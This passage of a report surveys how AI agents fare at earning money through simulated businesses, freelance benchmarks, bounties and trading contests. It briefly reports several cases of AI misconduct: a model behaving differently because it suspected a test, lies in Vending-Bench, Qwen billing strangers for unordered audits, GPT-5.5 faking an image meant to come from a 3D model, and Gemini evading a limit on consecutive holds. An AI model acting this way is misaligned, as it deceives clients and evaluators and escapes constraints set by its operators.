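A model's suspicion that it is being tested may also distort its score. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 identified the test as Vending-Bench 2 and recalled from the published paper that each product has a reference price and a set sensitivity to price changes. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customer complaints as test questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts, and it ranked 12th. A few weeks later, Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales in the Make Me a Million test.

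The real test was short and compared only three models, so it can't settle whether simulated rankings predict real performance. An Astra model came first in both tests, but Astra won the real one without selling anything.

### What a simulation can still measure

Simulations are most informative when agents do badly. A simulated vending machine has ready customers, no paperwork and a year to recover from mistakes, so an agent that goes bankrupt there is unlikely to do better with a real one. Doing well shows only that an agent can manage stock, prices and suppliers when demand is provided. Those skills are part of running a business, and agents were bad at them in early 2025. The forgotten orders and misread delivery dates in the first Vending-Bench also closely resemble the muddled schedules and the 5 a.m. delivery in Andon Labs' real businesses.

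Researchers can also change one thing at a time. Chen and colleagues ran the same models in Claude Code and Codex, two popular programming harnesses, instead of their own minimal harness. The agents took far fewer steps per simulated day and earned less. Someone who saw only the Claude Code and Codex results might have blamed the models for the lower earnings.

Testing for misconduct is also cheaper in a simulation, and it harms no one. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) had six agents trade as coffee farmers, roasters and retailers for 90 simulated days, and also tested whether agents under pressure to meet performance targets would inflate their numbers. The Vending-Bench lies had a real counterpart in September, when Qwen billed strangers for audits they hadn't ordered.

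Simulations also test whether agents fail only because they are shut out of the real world, since a simulated business doesn't require a phone number or a birth certificate. *Business Arena* (2026) had 15 models run a simulated cross-border shop. The best model ended with about nine times the net worth of the worst, but still fell well short of strategies designed by people. Agents earned less than a simple program in CEO-Bench and a quarter of the estimated potential in Vending-Bench 2. Even if agents could pass every real sign-up check, they would probably still run their businesses less profitably than a competent person.

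## Can agents earn by doing paid jobs for clients?

An agent could do one job at a time for clients who already know what they want, instead of running a business. Freelancers on sites such as Upwork design logos, edit videos and fix software for a fee agreed in advance. The best agent can now do about two-fifths of a sample of such jobs well enough for a client to accept. There are few documented cases of clients paying for an agent's work, and in each one people did an important part of the job.

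### How researchers price an agent's work

Researchers test agents on jobs that clients have already paid for. They give the agent the same brief and files and judge its work. If the work is good enough, they credit the agent with the original fee, although no client actually pays the agent.

The broadest test of this kind is the Remote Labor Index (RLI), built by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) recruited 358 experienced Upwork freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The index has 240 projects, most of them from these freelancers, in 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project includes the brief, the input files, the professional's finished work, and the reported hours and price. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost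 $200, but a few large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and about $633.

Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. A judgment takes about 11 minutes on average, and the judges agree 94% of the time.

In the first results from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, from October 2025, the best agent was Manus, which completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. The original fees for those projects totaled $1,720, only 1.2% of the possible $143,991, so Manus succeeded mostly at cheaper jobs. Each attempt had a computing budget of up to $30. If all 240 attempts had used the full amount, Manus would have spent $7,200 to complete $1,720 worth of work. Many of the agents' failures were crude, such as corrupt files, floor plans that didn't match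 the client's sketch, and in one case eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes.

Scores have since risen quickly. The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November ones from Anthropic's comparisons, which Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff*.

| Date | Model | Automation rate | Maximum computing budget per project |
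|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | $30 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | – |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | – |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | – |

Better models explain only part of the rise, because the agents' setup also improved. By July they had up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics chip when they needed one, and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent also reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. But the better setup seems unlikely to account for most of a sixteenfold increase. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the RLI result alone shows that Fable 5.2 can do important work that AI previously couldn't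 do.

The 41.3% could overstate what an agent would achieve with real clients. Each brief came from the freelancer who had finished the job and so knew what the client had ended up wanting. Real clients are often vague at first and change their minds later. The RLI also leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting for results. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that high scores on such self-contained tasks would not mean that AI can take over whole professions. The 41.3% could also understate what an agent would achieve, because the judges hold agents to the standard of a paid professional, and some clients would accept a rougher logo for a tenth of the price.

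### Software and office work

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, published in February 2025, covers only software. It uses 1,488 jobs from Upwork with total fees of $1 million. In about half of them, the model writes code that must pass automated tests that imitate a user. In the rest, it acts as a manager and picks the best of several freelancers' proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at launch, completing jobs worth about $400,000. By November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was solving about 80% of the coding jobs.

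More than half of the $1 million was assigned to management tasks, in which a model chose between proposals for a job. A model that chose correctly was credited with the job's entire fee, though no company pays a manager that much just to choose who does the work. The $400,000 was therefore a generous estimate of earnings, even before subtracting costs.

GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, covers 44 occupations. Professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet, and other professionals compared a model's version with a human's without knowing which was which. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the human in 71% of comparisons. GDPval's tasks mostly call for documents, which suit language models better than the animations and 3D models in the RLI. Many current rankings use GDPval-AA, a version with an automated judge. Mowshowitz reports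 that Opus 5.5 is still ahead of the more expensive Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA.

A high GDPval score doesn't show that a model is worth its price either. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, and write that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% of the available marks on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, which include graphic design and planning research projects. But a client who receives 65% of a job doesn't usually pay 65% of the fee, because someone has to find what is missing or wrong and fix it. That can take nearly as long as starting again.

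### Why "dollars earned" is not income

Suppose someone uses Fable 5.2 to take on 100 freelance jobs at $200 each, the median RLI price, and clients accept the finished work on 41 of them. The other figures are assumptions. The platform keeps 10% of each fee, and tokens cost $40 per job. A person paid $40 an hour spends half an hour checking each piece of work. Proposals and messages cost $20 for each job won.

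| | Change | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for all 100 jobs | | $20,000 |
| 59 rejected jobs | −$11,800 | $8,200 |
| Platform fees | −$820 | $7,380 |
| Tokens | −$4,000 | $3,380 |
| Checking | −$2,000 | $1,380 |
| Winning the jobs | −$2,000 | −$620 |

A benchmark would report $8,200 of "dollars earned," but the seller has lost $620. The seller pays for tokens, checking and proposals on all 100 jobs, and collects fees on only 41.

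The result depends heavily on the token cost. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per task on a coding test at its "high" effort setting. At that cost, the seller would make $2,708. The maximum setting averaged $44.70 per task, which would increase the seller's loss to $1,090. It also scored lower than a cheaper setting, so an agent that always uses the maximum could spend more on worse work.

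The table also leaves out the seller's reputation. A freelancer who failed 59 of 100 clients would get terrible reviews and soon have no clients. The seller would need to hold back the bad work or, better, turn down those jobs. An agent that knew in advance which 41 jobs it would do well could make a good living by accepting only those.

Agents were bad at judging finished work as recently as July. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on older models matched that of human judges. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%. At least about two-thirds of the work it approved would therefore have disappointed a client. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom that was supposed to come from a 3D model. The 3D model was malformed, but a judge had to open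 the file and look at the shapes to see this. Software is easier to check because an agent can run tests, so it may be the first field where a seller doesn't need a human checker.

### The client can use an agent too

A client could also try an agent first and hire a freelancer only if it fails. Let *H* be the freelancer's fee, *c* the token cost, *k* the cost of checking the work, and *p* the chance that the work is acceptable. The client's average saving per job is

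*pH* − *c* − *k*.

With a $200 fee, $40 of tokens and $20 of checking, the client breaks even when *p* is 30%. Trying Fable 5 first, with its 15.8% success rate, would have cost this client about $28 more per job than going straight to a freelancer. Fable 5.2 would save about $23. If these costs are roughly right, trying an agent first became worthwhile for a typical job sometime between July and November.

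Mazeika and colleagues measure savings by what they call autoflation, the percentage fall in the cost of completing all the RLI projects by the cheapest method that works. It counts the AI's cost only where the AI succeeds, and it leaves out the cost of checking. In this example it would give a saving of *p*(*H* − *c*), or about $66 per job, nearly three times the actual saving of $23.

These savings make it harder to sell an agent's work, because clients have little reason to pay a stranger $200 for something they can try themselves for $60. The market for small jobs already seems to be shrinking. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article about freelance platforms, reports that Upwork's managers told investors AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. Postings for writing jobs on Upwork fell 32% in 2025, and entry-level projects fell 29.3% in the first half of 2026. Contracts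 for generative AI and creative work grew 90% in a year, but the average income from each fell 13%.

Larger jobs pay more. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. But larger jobs usually involve more discussion with the client, which the RLI doesn't test.

### Bounties

A bounty is a reward for whoever first finds a security flaw or fixes a known bug. Bounties should suit agents, because nobody has to hire them and the payer cares mainly about whether the result is correct.

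The best-known success is XBOW, a startup whose agent looks for security flaws. In June 2025 XBOW reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs. The agent had produced nearly 1,060 reports. Companies had fixed the flaws described in 130 of them and confirmed another 303. The agent found the flaws by itself, but XBOW chose the targets partly by hand, and HackerOne's rules on automated tools required its security staff to review every report before submitting it. The account and the rewards belonged to the company. HackerOne ranks people by reputation points rather than dollars, so first place doesn't show that the rewards covered the cost of computing and reviewers. The case is good evidence that an agent can find flaws people will pay for, but not that it can run a bounty-hunting business.

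Bounties also get harder to win as agents succeed at them. *An AI agent tried to make money online for a day*, a post by EmaadS whose narrator introduces itself as Claude Opus 4.8, reports that small coding bounties attract between 8 and 150 attempts within hours. If everyone has the same chance of winning, a $100 bounty is worth $12.50 to each of 8 contestants and 67 cents to each of 150. At $6.72 of tokens per attempt, entering loses money on average once there are about 15 contestants.

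Reviewing submissions also costs money, and AI reports can be long, plausible and wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty program in January 2026 after receiving many poor AI reports. Sending a bad report costs a few cents, but reviewing it takes a maintainer perhaps an hour. Agents that find real flaws may therefore lose this source of income because other agents send bad reports.

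According to EmaadS's post, rewards on huntr, a site for reporting flaws in AI software, range from $20 to more than $1,500. The agent in the post worked for a day, making three small games and a cost calculator and entering two hackathons, but earned nothing. Outsiders can't verify the account, and a day is too short for most of these routes to pay. The post's claim that "the gate is never the work, it's the trust" is too strong, since even the best model fails most RLI projects.

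### Who is allowed to take the job

As of 2025, Upwork allowed freelancers to use AI in their work unless the client objected. But each account had to belong to a real person or company, and the terms restricted the use of bots to operate it. An agent could therefore do a freelancer's work but couldn't openly have its own account. Rules are stricter on sites that pay people to label data for training AI, because the buyers want human judgments. EmaadS's post describes using an AI there as fraud that leads to an immediate ban. Other sites could relax their rules if agents became reliable, but a data-labeling site that did so could no longer offer buyers the human judgments they want.

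In March 2024, the startup Cognition announced that its coding agent, Devin, had completed real jobs on Upwork. Carl Brown, a programmer, reviewed one of the demonstration videos and found that Devin had not delivered the instructions the client asked for, and that some of the errors it fixed were in its own code. Cognition had picked the listing, and the video didn't show a client hiring or paying Devin.

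Some marketplaces are built for agents. On RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, agents can hire people for errands such as taking photographs or attending an event. The agent's operator pays the person, so this doesn't count as income for the agent. Other marketplaces let agents sell services to one another, often through x402, a system for making small automatic payments online. In a post, EmaadS calls demand in these marketplaces a "mirage" and estimates that a new seller would earn about $0.

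Reliable figures for what agents earn on these marketplaces are hard to find. The number of payments alone would be misleading, because an operator with two agents can have them pay each other. The useful measure would be how much a seller earns from unconnected buyers after refunds and costs.

### Doing the job or getting hired

Whether agents' earnings are now limited by their ability to do the work or to get hired depends on the kind of work. Models finish many software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and had solved most of SWE-Lancer's coding jobs by late 2025. For small software jobs, getting hired is probably the harder part, as finding customers was for the agents in Bottleneck Labs' September trial and is for many people with one-person businesses.

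In design, video and architecture, agents are still seriously limited by their ability to do the work. An agent that can handle a day of programming may still fail at an hour of other work, because success on the RLI doesn't fall as the human's working time rises. According to the Center for AI Safety, models finish some work in minutes that would take a person hours, such as digital art, but can't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music.

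Reputation may be starting to matter less in getting hired. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts. After ChatGPT came out, a freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired in the kinds of work most exposed to AI, while the hourly rate became more useful. This should help a new agent with no reviews and a low price, but every other agent can charge little too, and demand in those kinds of work fell by about 7%.

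The two limits are also connected, because as agents get better at the work, clients have less need to hire someone to run one for them. A seller then has to offer something the client can't get from the same model, such as a guarantee, knowledge of the client's business, or someone to hold responsible for mistakes, and so far people provide most of that.

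## Do conventional trading bots already earn money autonomously?

Most of the agents described so far failed to find customers, but a trader doesn't need to find any. On a stock exchange, sellers take the best price offered, whoever is buying. Trading bots, programs that place market orders automatically, have operated this way for decades. Most follow fixed rules or a statistical model and contain no language model. The best make a great deal of money without anyone approving each trade.

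Conventional bots account for a large share of trading, but the biggest figures include software that earns nothing. Australia's markets regulator, ASIC (2025), estimates that algorithms account for about 85% of trading in the country's listed shares. Many of those algorithms only carry out a person's decision. A pension fund that wants a million shares may use one to split the order into small pieces so its buying doesn't push up the price. Coalition Greenwich, a research firm, finds that traders at investment institutions put nearly 40% of their trading through algorithms.

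High-frequency trading, in which bots trade very quickly, mostly with their firm's own money, is more relevant to the question. WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* puts it at just over half of US share trading and 24% to 43% of Europe's. But these figures measure trading volume, not profit, and a bot can trade all day without making a profit.

### Where the profit comes from

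A market maker offers to buy and sell the same asset at slightly different prices and earns the difference. Suppose a bot offers to buy a share at $10.00 and sell it at $10.02. If it buys 1,000 shares from one investor and sells them to another a few seconds later, it earns $20. The investors are paying for the convenience of not having to wait for each other. But if the price drops to $9.90 while the bot holds the shares, it loses $100, which is the profit from five successful rounds.

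Arbitrage means buying an asset in one market and selling it for more in another. If a share costs $50.00 on one exchange and buyers on another are offering $50.03, a bot that trades 1,000 shares makes $30 before fees. The gap lasts only until the first bot closes it, often by trading with a market maker that hasn't updated its prices yet.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured these races using nine weeks of messages to the London Stock Exchange in 2015, including the failed orders that ordinary market data leaves out. The average stock in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, while a person takes roughly 200,000 microseconds to react to a flash of light. Six firms won 82% of the races. The average race was worth about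 £2, but races made up 22% of trading in those stocks, and the researchers estimated that such races were worth around $5 billion a year across the world's share markets.

A bot that wins only slightly more than half its trades can still make money if it trades enough. Aquilina and colleagues report that the head of Virtu, a high-frequency trading firm, indicated that about 51% to 52% of its trades make money. Suppose each trade independently wins or loses $1, with a 51.5% chance of winning. The average gain is 3 cents per trade. After 100 trades, the bot has only a 58% chance of being ahead. After a million, it can expect to be ahead by about $30,000, give or take a thousand or two.

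Other bots compete over the order of transactions on blockchains, the shared ledgers that record crypto trades in batches called blocks. On Ethereum, one of the largest, many trades are visible to everyone before they go into a block, and a bot can pay to have its own trades placed just before or after someone else's. Suppose a token trades at $1.00 and a customer's order for 10,000 tokens is waiting. A bot first buys 5,000 at an average of $1.005, which pushes up the price. The customer then pays an average of $1.02 instead of $1.01, which pushes the price up further. The bot sells its tokens at an average of $1.025 and makes $100 before fees, the same amount the customer overpaid. Traders call this a sandwich, and unlike market making, it provides no service to the customer.

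Many blockchain bots look profitable only when the fees for their failed attempts are left out. Base and Optimism, two cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum, keep pending trades private, so bots there send large numbers of orders without knowing whether an opportunity will exist when they arrive. *There Will Be Spam* (Pahari, Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2026) studied bots that look for price gaps or for shaky loans, where a bot can repay part of the debt and receive the borrower's collateral at a discount. On Base, about 2% of attempts succeeded. Judged by successful attempts alone, 82% of the bots there made a profit, but only 28% did once fees for failed attempts were included. On Optimism, the share fell from 60% to 24%. It barely changed on Ethereum, where bots can use services that drop failing orders before anyone pays for them. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) found that the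 median trade resembling a sandwich on the cheaper networks made a net profit close to zero.

Bots that do make money from trades pay much of it to others. Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, estimate that 19 operators took in $233.8 million over 19 months from price gaps between Ethereum and conventional crypto exchanges. The operators paid about $144 million of that to the companies that assemble Ethereum's blocks, in return for a good position in the block, and kept around $90 million. Wintermute, the largest operator, kept $24.3 million of its $71.4 million, though it has close ties to one of the block builders, so some of what it paid may have gone to an affiliate. One small operator paid the builders about twice what it took in. None of these figures subtract the cost of programmers.

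### What the bot decides

A market-making bot at a large trading firm places the trades, but people chose the market, wrote and tested the strategy, and revise it when rivals get faster. The firm supplies the capital, pays the costs and keeps the profit. It can also switch the bot off. In Australia, ASIC's rules require a "kill switch" and treat every order as one the firm knowingly sent.

Trading firms cover their costs far better than the operators of Luna or Mona. Jane Street, a New York trading firm, earned $6.9 billion of net income on $10.1 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2025, according to Capital Brief's *Jane Street beats JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs with record USD10.1b trading haul*. The $6.9 billion is what remained after paying for computers and programmers, but not all of it came from bots.

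A bot's speed is also its main danger, because it can repeat a mistake as quickly as a good trade. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million after a 45-minute fault. The program responsible was an order router, which splits customers' orders into smaller pieces and sends them to exchanges, and wasn't designed to make a profit.

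The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the loss to new code that a technician installed on only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned it on. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that triggered the stop and never retested the function. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders, turning 212 small customer orders into four million trades, about 19,000 for each.

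Knight also had people watching its systems. Before the market opened, the systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit didn't stop the router. Technicians then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function on those as well. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute during the fault. A group of investors saved it from bankruptcy, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*.

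Human approval stopped the one-dollar Cybertruck deal at Andon Labs, but a trading bot that competes in microseconds can't wait for a person to approve each trade. People have to set limits in advance that stop the bot automatically. Knight had set limits but hadn't connected them to any system that could stop its trading.

### What the capital would have earned anyway

A pension fund with $10 billion in a plain index fund, which simply holds every share in a market index, gains $1 billion in a year when the index returns 10%. That is about eleven times what the 19 crypto arbitrage operators kept in 19 months, and it takes no skill at all. The gain is a return on capital, a reward for owning something and bearing the risk that its price will fall. To find out what a bot earned by trading, one has to subtract what the same money would have made at the same risk:

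trading gain = *P* − *K*[*r* + *β*(*m* − *r*)]

Here *P* is the bot's profit after costs, *K* is its capital, *r* is the interest rate on cash and *m* is the return on the index. Beta (*β*) is the percentage by which the bot's holdings tend to move when the index moves by 1%.

Suppose a bot makes $12 million in a year on $100 million of capital, while cash pays 4% and the index returns 10%.

| When the index moves 1%, the bot's holdings move | Gain from the same risk without trading | Trading gain |
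|---|---|---|
| 0% | $4 million | +$8 million |
| 1% | $10 million | +$2 million |
| 2% | $16 million | −$4 million |

The same $12 million can therefore reflect good or bad trading. A market maker that holds almost nothing overnight belongs near the top row, while a bot that borrows to buy more shares in a rising market belongs near the bottom. Even with this calculation, one good year may be luck. *β* also measures only the risk of moving with the market, so it would not have reflected the risk of a forgotten function on an eighth server.

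Jane Street's results combine the two kinds of gain. Its record $39.6 billion of trading revenue in 2025 includes gains on long-term investments, according to Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026), in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month in a decade*. The firm had invested early in AI companies such as Anthropic. Credit for those investments belongs to whoever at the firm chose them, not to a bot that quotes prices in milliseconds.

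In July 2026 Jane Street lost about $15 billion, partly on Asian shares and partly on its stake in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bets on AI. eFinancialCareers, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the firm had put $2.5 billion into the fund, and that the stake grew to $10 billion before losing up to $7 billion that month. Meanwhile, a Jane Street partner wrote that its short-term trading "seems more profitable than ever," Doherty and colleagues report. The firm's total revenue therefore overstated how well its bots performed in 2025 and understated it in July.

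The correction is probably small for the fastest bots, because they hold each position so briefly that they need little capital for the profit they make. They also can't grow much by adding capital, because a firm can win a £2 race only once, however much money it has.

### Do bots count?

Some would say that trading bots proved long ago that machines can earn money autonomously. A market-making bot decides what to buy, at what price and when to stop, thousands of times a day, without asking anyone. The firm supplies the capital and chooses the market, but a bank does the same for a human trader, whose manager can also stop him trading, and people still say that he earns his pay. Nor does a person necessarily write the bot's rules any more. ASIC describes a growing role for machine learning in trading and warns that the complexity of AI models can make their decisions hard to understand.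 If a firm's programmers can't explain why a bot bought something, it is odd to call the purchase their decision.

The opposing view is that a bot is an instrument, and its profit should be credited to the skill of its designers. A snack machine also takes money unattended, but people don't credit the machine with earning it. The designers' work also continues after the bot starts trading. Aquilina and colleagues note that traders measured the speed race in milliseconds a decade earlier, and by 2021 in microseconds and even nanoseconds. A bot left unchanged for those ten years would have lost almost every race. In crypto arbitrage, Wu and colleagues counted 23 major operators before October 2024 and only 11 still active by early 2025. Jane Street had 3,500 employees in its record year, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026), which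 suggests that its trading systems still depend on people.

Both arguments lead to implausible conclusions when taken to their limits. If good design gives the designers all the credit, no AI could ever earn anything, because people designed every language model too. And a snack machine would count as earning money on its own if acting without approval were enough.

One side takes autonomy to mean the absence of supervision and the other breadth of choice, and a bot can have either without the other. The two sides could therefore agree on every fact here and still disagree about whether trading bots are autonomous.

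| | Who approves each act | What the machine can choose | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snack machine | Nobody | Nothing | Often |
| Market-making bot | Nobody | Prices and quantities, in markets that people picked | Often, at the leading firms |
| Andon Labs' office agents, August 2025 | A person, for purchases | Stock, prices and discounts | None worth mentioning |
| Agents in the Make Me a Million test | Nobody, for most steps | The business itself | None |

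Automated systems make a profit less often when they have more to decide for themselves. This pattern may be partly an illusion, since trading bots have had decades of refinement and the ones that lost money are no longer running. But there is good reason to expect it, because people can prepare a bot for a narrow task by finding the opportunity and testing a strategy on past prices, while an agent told only to make money has to find the opportunity itself.

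A good market-making bot covers its costs and finds its own trades, so it has some economic autonomy, and more than the instrument view allows. But people found the line of business and have to keep it going. If the gap between buying and selling prices in its market disappears, the bot will stop trading or start losing money. It won't look for another market unless someone has programmed it to, and it won't start a different kind of business, whereas a language model with a brokerage account could at least consider both.

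One way to test the instrument view is to run a profitable bot for a year without changing its code or machines. If it were still earning more than the ordinary return on its capital at the end, it would be hard to argue that its designers were doing the earning day by day. The bot would probably fail within months in the fastest markets, but it might last for years in a quiet market with few rivals.

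## Do language models make money when they trade?

Unlike a conventional trading bot, a language model could read about any company and estimate what its shares are worth. Since late 2025, several organizations have given models trading accounts, some with real money. Most of the accounts lost money, and no published gain has lasted long enough to rule out luck.

### How a language model places a trade

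The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, from the startup Nof1. In its first season, six models each had $10,000 to trade on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, every two or three minutes Nof1's software sends each model its instructions, recent prices and trading volumes for six cryptocurrencies, statistics calculated from them, and the state of its account. The model gets no news and no record of what it did before, except the exit plans for its open positions.

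The model trades perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. It can open a position, close one or do nothing. It can go long to profit if the price rises or short to profit if it falls. It chooses its leverage, which lets it hold a position worth up to 20 times what it puts down. It must also give a confidence score and an exit plan, with one price for taking the profit and another for cutting the loss.

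On October 19, 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about $10,260 in its account and bought 0.62 Bitcoin at $108,026, a position worth about $67,000. It planned to sell at $111,000, or at $106,361 if the price fell. It reviewed the position 443 times over almost 16 hours and made no changes before Bitcoin reached $111,000. The 2.75% rise earned it about $1,840, or 18% of the account, while a 1.5% fall to the lower selling price would have cost it about $1,030.

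Exchanges charge fees on the whole position, not just the trader's own money. If the fee is 0.045% each way (an assumed rate), buying and selling $67,000 of Bitcoin costs about $60, or 0.6% of Claude's account. Ten such trades a day would use up 6% of the account. In Nof1's early test runs, the agents kept taking gains that were smaller than the fees. Nof1 then told them to make fewer, larger trades and to bet more when they were more confident. The instruction about confidence was odd, because Nof1 also found that the models' confidence seemed unrelated to how well they traded.

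Small details of the harness also mattered. When Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them as oldest to newest, even though the prompt explained the order. This mistake makes a rising market look like a falling one. In a test version that allowed no more than three "hold" decisions in a row, Gemini 2.5 Flash got around the limit by filing a new trading plan and then holding again.

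### Alpha Arena

The first season ran for 17 days from October 18, 2025, with real money and no human intervention. The returns below come from Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, posted the balances, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

| Model | Return | Balance the founder posted |
|---|---|---|
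| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% | $4,126 |

The two sets of figures match for the winners but not for the losers, possibly because open positions were valued differently. Together, the six models lost between 28% and 30% of their money. Qwen made only 43 trades, while Gemini made 238 and paid fees on all of them. Sina notes that Nof1 did not compare the models' results with buying and holding Bitcoin.

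A week before the end, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money, according to *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025). Then the market turned, and most of the gains disappeared. Ross simulated a trader that bought and sold the same coins at random, about as often and with similar leverage. It matched the best model's profit a week before the end about 10% of the time. With six independent random traders, the chance that at least one would do so is 47%.

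Nof1 ran a second contest, Season 1.5, for two weeks from November 20. Eight models traded tokens that track US technology shares, such as Nvidia and Tesla. Each had four accounts of $10,000, for a total of $320,000. In one account the model had no special rules, in another it had to limit its losses strictly, in a third it could see how its rivals were doing, and in the fourth it could use maximum leverage. Overall, the models lost about a third of the money, and only six of the 32 accounts made a profit, according to a Bloomberg report republished by ThinkAdvisor (2026).

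Four of those six accounts belonged to Grok 4.20. Aigazine reports that it gained 34.6% in the account where it could see its rivals, and between 0.5% and 3.7% in the other three. The other seven models made a profit in two of their 28 accounts. A single correct guess could have lifted all four of Grok's accounts, because it traded the same few shares in each over the same fortnight.

Qwen, the winner of the first season, was down about 40% on average shortly after the second contest closed, and DeepSeek, the runner-up, had lost about as much. Qwen had also begun trading often. In the contest where models could see their rivals, it made 1,418 trades, compared with Grok's 158. The market, the prompts and some of the models had changed between seasons, so the reversal doesn't prove that Qwen's first win was luck, but the win was a poor guide to Qwen's later returns. As of late November 2026,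 Nof1 had not started Season 2, which it plans to run for longer and with more comparisons.

### Currencies, and 3,505 small accounts

The University of Hong Kong's business school began a longer test in April 2026. Its report, *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), covers six weeks of trading by ten models, mostly in major currencies, with some precious metals and a share index. Each model started with $100,000 and had the same tools, leverage settings and live prices. The school calls the trading live but doesn't say whether the combined $1 million was real money. It compares the models with one another rather than with a passive investment.

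Qwen had the best return, 9.9%, though one passage of the announcement credits Kimi instead. Kimi and ByteDance's Seed also made money, and GPT and GLM roughly broke even. Claude and MiniMax had substantial losses, and DeepSeek lost the most, 15.1%. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000 trades, while the three most successful models made between 500 and 800. Grok made only about 200, so the number of trades may matter less than one would expect from the fees. The school warns against treating six weeks as a measure of long-term ability.

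*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers far more accounts. In February and March 2026, users put real ether, a cryptocurrency, into 3,505 accounts, where agents running on the same Qwen model traded 12 joke tokens for 21 days. The agents ran 7.5 million times, or about once every 14 minutes per account, and showed no ability to predict whether prices would rise or fall. From June to August, a second group of agents traded perpetual futures, mostly with pretend money. That group lost money and did worse than a benchmark for retail investors. With thousands of accounts, a few lucky ones can't dominate the result as they can in a contest among six models. But all the accounts in the first group traded during the same three weeks, so their results cover only one sample of market conditions.

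### How much luck can explain

If six traders have no skill and each has an even chance of a gain, the chance that all six lose is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64, so at least one gains about 98% of the time. A contest like Alpha Arena will therefore nearly always include a model that makes money, even if none of them has skill.

ThinkAdvisor reports that Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, looked at 11 such contests and found at least one profitable model in each. If each contest had six independent traders with no skill and an even chance of profit, all 11 would have at least one profitable trader 84% of the time. But the median model made a profit in only two of the 11 contests, compared with about half expected by chance. The models may be doing slightly worse than chance, as expected of traders who pay fees, although a falling market could have hurt results in several contests at once.

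The size of a gain matters too, and the usual way to judge it is the Sharpe ratio. This is a trader's average return above the interest on cash, divided by the standard deviation of the returns, which measures how much they vary. A trader who averages 10% a year above cash, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a yearly ratio of 1. The strength of the evidence that the average isn't just luck is roughly

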